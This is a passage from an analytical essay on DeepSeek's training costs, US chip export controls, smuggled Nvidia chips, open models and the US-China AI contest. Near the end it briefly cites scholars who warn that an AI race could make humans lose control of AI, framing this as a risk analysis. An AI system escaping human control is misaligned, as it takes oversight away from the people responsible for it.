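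In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory that called the $5.6 million figure "misleading" because it omits the true cost of data that DeepSeek obtained by distillation. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies offered no cost accounting of their own. The advisory also links the distillation campaign to V3 and R1, but most of the models it lists as targets, including Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4, came out after both and could have helped DeepSeek only with updates and successors. Some versions of GPT-4 on the list are old enough to have helped with V3 and R1, and the agencies date the start of the campaign to late 2024, when DeepSeek was finishing V3.

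Even if the agencies are right, buying the data would have added little to the training cost. The 800,000 examples for R1 contain about 4.3 billion tokens, which would have cost about $260,000 at o1's list price of $60 per million. The advisory's objection makes sense only if "true cost" means the cost of the American research behind the answers, which no company would include in its training costs.

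International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) relays reports that DeepSeek trained newer models on the outputs of an OpenAI model from 2026. This latest accusation therefore has no bearing on the 2025 figures.

### Cheaper models and larger budgets

At the end of the February guide, Metz wrote that DeepSeek's methods were "poised to significantly reduce the cost of building AI." This could mean that a model of a given quality would become cheaper to build, or that companies would spend less.

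Costs were already falling. Amodei wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months after the original GPT-4, outscored it on almost every test at about a tenth of the price to users. Patel and colleagues expected costs to fall another fivefold by the end of 2025 and thought Western laboratories would copy DeepSeek's improvements almost at once. It is hard to determine how much DeepSeek contributed to the decline because the leading American companies rarely publish the cost of their training runs.

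Total spending, by contrast, rose. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. By October 2026, Fortune reported, they planned to spend as much as $740 billion that year, about 80% more.

Amodei had predicted this in January 2025. In his example, a $10 million model can do 40% of some set of coding tasks and a $100 million model can do 60%. An invention that doubles efficiency lets a company reach 40% for $5 million, but a better model is worth so much more that the company will keep its budget and train something stronger. Amodei's company buys many chips and had an interest in defending such budgets, but the spending since then fits his account.

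The totals cover more than training, since the same data centres also run models for customers and provide other cloud services. DeepSeek didn't set off the increase. On 24 January 2025, the day after Metz and Tobin's article and three days before the market fall, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would raise its capital spending that year by about 60%, to between $60 billion and $65 billion, according to RADII's *Underdog Chinese AI DeepSeek Shakes Up the Tech World*. Meta plans to spend up to $145 billion in 2026.

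## Export controls and the race between the United States and China

American companies could respond to DeepSeek by buying more chips, but DeepSeek had fewer legal ways to do so because the US government has limited sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In the January article that The Star reprinted, Metz and Tobin wrote in their own voice that V3 raised questions about the "unintended consequences" of these controls, which had forced Chinese researchers "to get creative" with free tools from the internet. Jeffrey Ding, who studies technology and international relations at George Washington University, supported them, saying the chip shortage had forced DeepSeek to train more efficiently to stay competitive.

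Four days later Metz repeated the claim almost word for word, without citing Ding. He gave one sentence to the opposing view of some experts, who still favoured the controls because they were recent and would hold China back more over time.

DeepSeek designed most of its cost-saving methods itself, so the remark about free tools applies better to Sky-T1, the Berkeley system built on Alibaba's models. That makes Ding's version the one worth testing.

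### The rules and the H800

The October 2022 rule barred a chip only if it reached both a processing score of 4,800 and a data exchange rate of 600 gigabytes per second with other chips. The processing score is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800 and exchanges 900 gigabytes per second, so Nvidia couldn't sell it in China. The H800 calculates just as fast, but Nvidia cut its exchange rate to 400 gigabytes per second, which made it legal to sell there.

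According to CSIS, US officials assumed that Chinese buyers would have to use the V100, a chip from 2017, and that Nvidia would need years to design anything better for them. They didn't know that Nvidia could blow tiny fuses on finished A100s, the H100's predecessor, to slow their connections to other chips. Nvidia sold these as the A800, and the H800 needed only minor re-engineering. Officials understood the problem by December 2022 but took until October 2023 to fix it. In the twelve months before the fix, Nvidia sold more than $9 billion of products to China, though not all of them were for AI.

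The October 2023 rule dropped the limit on data exchange, so a high processing score alone was enough to bar a chip. The H800's score was more than three times the processing limit. Nvidia responded with the H20, which calculates far more slowly. The January 2025 rule, which Metz and Tobin mentioned, dealt with chips reaching China through other countries and did not change the H800's status. The Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

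### Whether scarcity made DeepSeek efficient

Some of V3's engineering was clearly a response to the H800's slow links. DeepSeek set aside part of every chip to handle data traffic and limited how many machines each token could be sent to. With faster links, it would have had less reason to do either. In July 2024, five months before V3, DeepSeek's founder, Liang, said that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem," not money, according to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, a translated interview. He added that DeepSeek studied new designs to build stronger models with limited resources.

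Liang's companies were pursuing efficiency before the controls existed. High-Flyer made money by trading fast, and CSIS describes it as obsessed with efficient computing. High-Flyer's cluster of 10,000 A100s, Fire-Flyer 2, predates the first of the controls. DeepSeek reported in a 2024 paper that the cluster came close to the performance of Nvidia's own systems at about half the cost. Liang told his interviewer that the compressed attention that makes V3 cheap to run began as one young researcher's idea. This technique saves memory, and the H800 has as much memory as the H100.

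Mixture of experts is the hardest case for Ding's argument, because it accounts for most of V3's saving over Meta's model and puts extra load on the links that Nvidia had slowed. DeepSeek may have chosen it because it had few chips, but Mistral in France, which faced no such controls, used the same general method. Metz's word "forced" is too strong, because the controls probably influenced how DeepSeek made its design work more than its decision to look for savings.

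Amodei also denied that the controls were the main cause of DeepSeek's inventiveness, but his reason is weaker. He argued that DeepSeek was not much shorter of chips than American laboratories, a claim that relies on the unconfirmed figure of 50,000. CSIS reports Liang as saying that the restrictions make Chinese companies use two to four times as much computing power for the same result. But in the July 2024 interview, at least, Liang attributed a gap of that size to weaker model design, training and use of data, not to chips.

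### Whether the controls had failed

V3 is good evidence that the 2022 rule failed, because the rule let Nvidia keep selling China chips close to the best in the world. It provides little evidence about the 2023 rule, because DeepSeek could have bought its H800s legally before the October 2023 ban and kept using them afterward.

CSIS adds that efficiency gains don't show the controls were pointless, since nobody knows what DeepSeek would have built with more chips. In early 2025 the largest AI cluster, owned by Elon Musk's xAI, had 200,000 H100s, about 100 times as many chips as DeepSeek used for V3. Nvidia also couldn't make enough chips to meet demand, so any it sold to China would have left fewer for other customers, mostly American ones.

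Amodei argued that DeepSeek's releases made the controls more important because, if companies put every saving into stronger models, the country with more chips gains more from each new method. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to need millions of chips. He did not believe the controls were ever meant to keep China from getting a few tens of thousands. He wrote that smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $100 billion. The argument holds even if DeepSeek's cost figure is exactly right, but it requires that China be unable to make enough good chips of its own in the meantime.

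Gregory Allen, who directs the AI centre at CSIS, suspected that Beijing wanted Americans to conclude that the export controls had failed. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *What is DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company upending the stock market?*, he said that DeepSeek's innovation was real but that the timing of R1's release, on the day of Trump's inauguration, was political. He compared it to Huawei's launch of a new phone during talks on export controls in 2023. China does have that motive, but the date is weak evidence that the timing was political, because Chinese New Year fell nine days later and was an ordinary reason to publish that week.

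Metz's one sentence in favor of export controls has held up well. DeepSeek had to stop new sign-ups when demand for its app surged in early 2025. The company blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thought a shortage of chips was far more likely. When DeepSeek released its next major model, V4, in April 2026, it admitted that it lacked the chips to offer the larger version to most customers. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, reports this in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) and credits the controls with helping to create the American lead.

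Liang seems to agree about the shortage. In *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, a July 2026 report for the Chinese outlet Yicai, Zhang quotes meeting minutes in which Liang tells investors that every difference between the two countries' AI comes down to computing power. DeepSeek hasn't confirmed the minutes. The minutes also mention China's lower investment, so the controls are only part of the explanation. Liang is also raising money, which gives him reason to stress a problem that money can help solve.

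### Which chips DeepSeek has used

US officials told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s, obtained despite the controls. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, which also describes that exchange, reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek had acknowledged for the first time that it owned A100s. It had used them to prepare experiments with a smaller model before R1. But High-Flyer had acquired its A100s before the US restricted them, and NSDPI's *Deepseek's Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025) had already described the cluster in February, citing DeepSeek's own paper.

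The allegations about newer chips are more serious, because the US has never allowed the sale of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the successors to Hopper, to China. In December 2025, Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relayed a report that smugglers had installed Blackwells in data centres abroad, waited for inspectors to approve them, then taken them apart and shipped them to China. In February, a senior US official said DeepSeek had trained its coming model on Blackwells, probably in Inner Mongolia, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). The official wouldn't say how the government knew. DeepSeek named its training chips in the V3 report but not in the V4 report.

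Will DePue published the first technical evidence in November 2026, in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. Before training, a program fills a model with random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. The chip divides this job among its processor cores, so chips with different numbers of cores arrange the numbers differently. Training changes the numbers but leaves faint traces of the originals. DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout for the ones that best matched those traces.

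DeepSeek's V3 matched Hopper chips. The smaller version of V4 matched Blackwell chips with 148 cores, and the larger version matched Blackwell chips with 152. Chance alone should produce a best match of about 8 standard deviations in a search of that size, while the strongest evidence for the six Chinese models that matched Blackwell ranged from 49 to 1,385 standard deviations. The method correctly identified the hardware for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed it.

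This is strong evidence that DeepSeek started V4 on Blackwells, and makes it likely that the company also trained V4 on them. It doesn't show where the chips were or whether anybody broke the law. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* that Chinese companies may have acquired the chips through subsidiaries abroad, a gap that the administration tried to close with new guidance in June. The method also can't be used to check DeepSeek's account of V3, because the H800 and the H100 leave the same pattern.

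According to the minutes that Zhang saw, DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 H-series chips, most of them delivered in the previous two months, so it would have had fewer than 10,000 when it trained V4. That fits DePue's estimate of 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells for the larger version, which equal roughly 5,000 H100s. It is harder to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's count for early 2025. Even if each of the 30,000 H20s in that count is worth only 15% of an H100, the total is about 24,500 H100 equivalents, though DeepSeek shared those chips with High-Flyer.

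US policy has since loosened, though Blackwell chips remain off limits. Trump decided in December 2025 to let Chinese companies buy the H200, the best of the Hopper chips, but disputes over the conditions were still holding up shipments in February. Mills (2026), in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*, reports that the Commerce Department approved sales to a company whose Beijing office appeared vacant and whose owners had links to a blacklisted fund.

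Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the White House adviser David Sacks argue that sales to China discourage Huawei and other rivals from catching up. According to Mills, Nvidia's share of China's AI server market fell from about 95% in 2022 to 55% in 2025, while Chinese chipmakers' share reached 41%. The growth of Chinese chipmakers is a more convincing unintended consequence of export controls than the one Metz described, although China was trying to make its own chips long before 2022.

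### The Sputnik comparison

Near the start of his 27 January article, Metz quoted Marc Andreessen calling DeepSeek "AI's Sputnik moment", a reference to the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. He described Andreessen only as a venture capitalist. The Philadelphia Inquirer added that Andreessen had advised Trump on technology policy and had warned that too much regulation would help China get ahead. Readers could not tell from Metz's article that the comparison supported a political argument.

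The Sputnik comparison describes the American reaction better than the technology. The Soviet Union put a satellite in orbit before the United States did, whereas DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model. Amodei judged V3 close to American models seven to ten months older. DeepSeek also published its methods, so its American competitors could use them at once. CSIS thought the real surprise was that such advances came from a Chinese laboratory.

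### Open models

Ion Stoica, the Berkeley computer scientist behind Sky-T1, warned Metz and Tobin that the open-source community's centre of gravity was moving to China, which he called a possible "huge danger for the US." If the best free models are Chinese, the argument goes, American developers will build on them and China will become the centre of AI research. Stoica had just built on Alibaba's models himself. His forecast proved accurate. By April 2026, Chinese models had more downloads than American ones on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, according to Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor, in the Council on Foreign Relations article.

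Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on social media that DeepSeek showed open models overtaking closed ones rather than China overtaking the United States. That view suited Meta, and Metz and Isaac's article of 29 January likewise treated DeepSeek's success as support for Meta's strategy. LeCun was right that open release helps others catch up, but open models had not overtaken closed ones. R1 had roughly matched OpenAI's o1, and OpenAI had already announced a stronger model, o3.

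Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors that day that the world would settle on one open-source standard and that it should be American "for our own national advantage" (Oreskovic, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg*). Meta can afford to give models away because it earns its money from advertising. Liang gave less patriotic reasons for doing the same. He told his interviewer that sharing work earned respect and attracted talented people, and that rivals would catch up with closed models anyway.

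Metz and Tobin gave one sentence to critics of open models, who say people could use them to spread disinformation or cause other serious harm. A developer can't recall weights once others have downloaded them. Amodei, whose company sells access to closed models, told ChinaTalk that openness is mostly a "red herring" and that what matters is how powerful a model is. He wouldn't want China to get a very powerful one, whether by theft or free release.

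### How far apart the two countries are

In "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. The best American open model, from Amazon, was about six months behind. Epoch AI's "Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber" (October 2026) found a larger gap in cybersecurity. DeepSeek's own estimates vary more. Its V4 report in April gave three to six months, while the minutes of Liang's meeting gave 12 to 18.

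The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. A model can do well on public benchmarks and still be weaker at other work, and American companies have stronger, unreleased models. A three-month gap doesn't show that China can keep up without American chips, because DePue found that Kimi K3.1 Pro also began on Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

### Whether it is a race

Metz's articles of 23 and 27 January both refer to "the global A.I. race" as a fact, without attribution, though scholars disagree about it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and that an American rush could provoke it to start. They warn that the United States could lose such a race, that the race could set off a war, and that humans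 could lose control of the AI.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) cites Amodei's essay among sources for the view that whoever builds such AI first could dominate everyone else. It also quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a critic of the race narrative, who says this would require AI that can speed up AI research and a leader that can then keep its advantage indefinitely. He considers this plausible at some point, but it is much more than Metz's readers would have understood by a race.

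Competition between companies is easier to establish than competition between countries. According to the minutes, DeepSeek aims to cut its lag to three to six months. Horowitz thinks the countries are competing too, but that the most important contest is over who puts AI to use fastest, and that cheap, open models matter more in that contest than the best scores.

Metz and Tobin mentioned military use and disinformation among the risks, but none of the four articles discusses loss of control over AI. Amodei takes that danger seriously and still defends competing with China. He told ChinaTalk that one law can bind all American companies but nothing can bind both countries, so neither will slow down while they are evenly matched. With a two-year lead, he said, the United States could spend six months making its systems safe. Rendall and colleagues instead expect that trying to stay ahead will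 weaken safety rules. Most of the public estimates put the American lead at well under a year, which leaves much less time for safety work than in Amodei's example.
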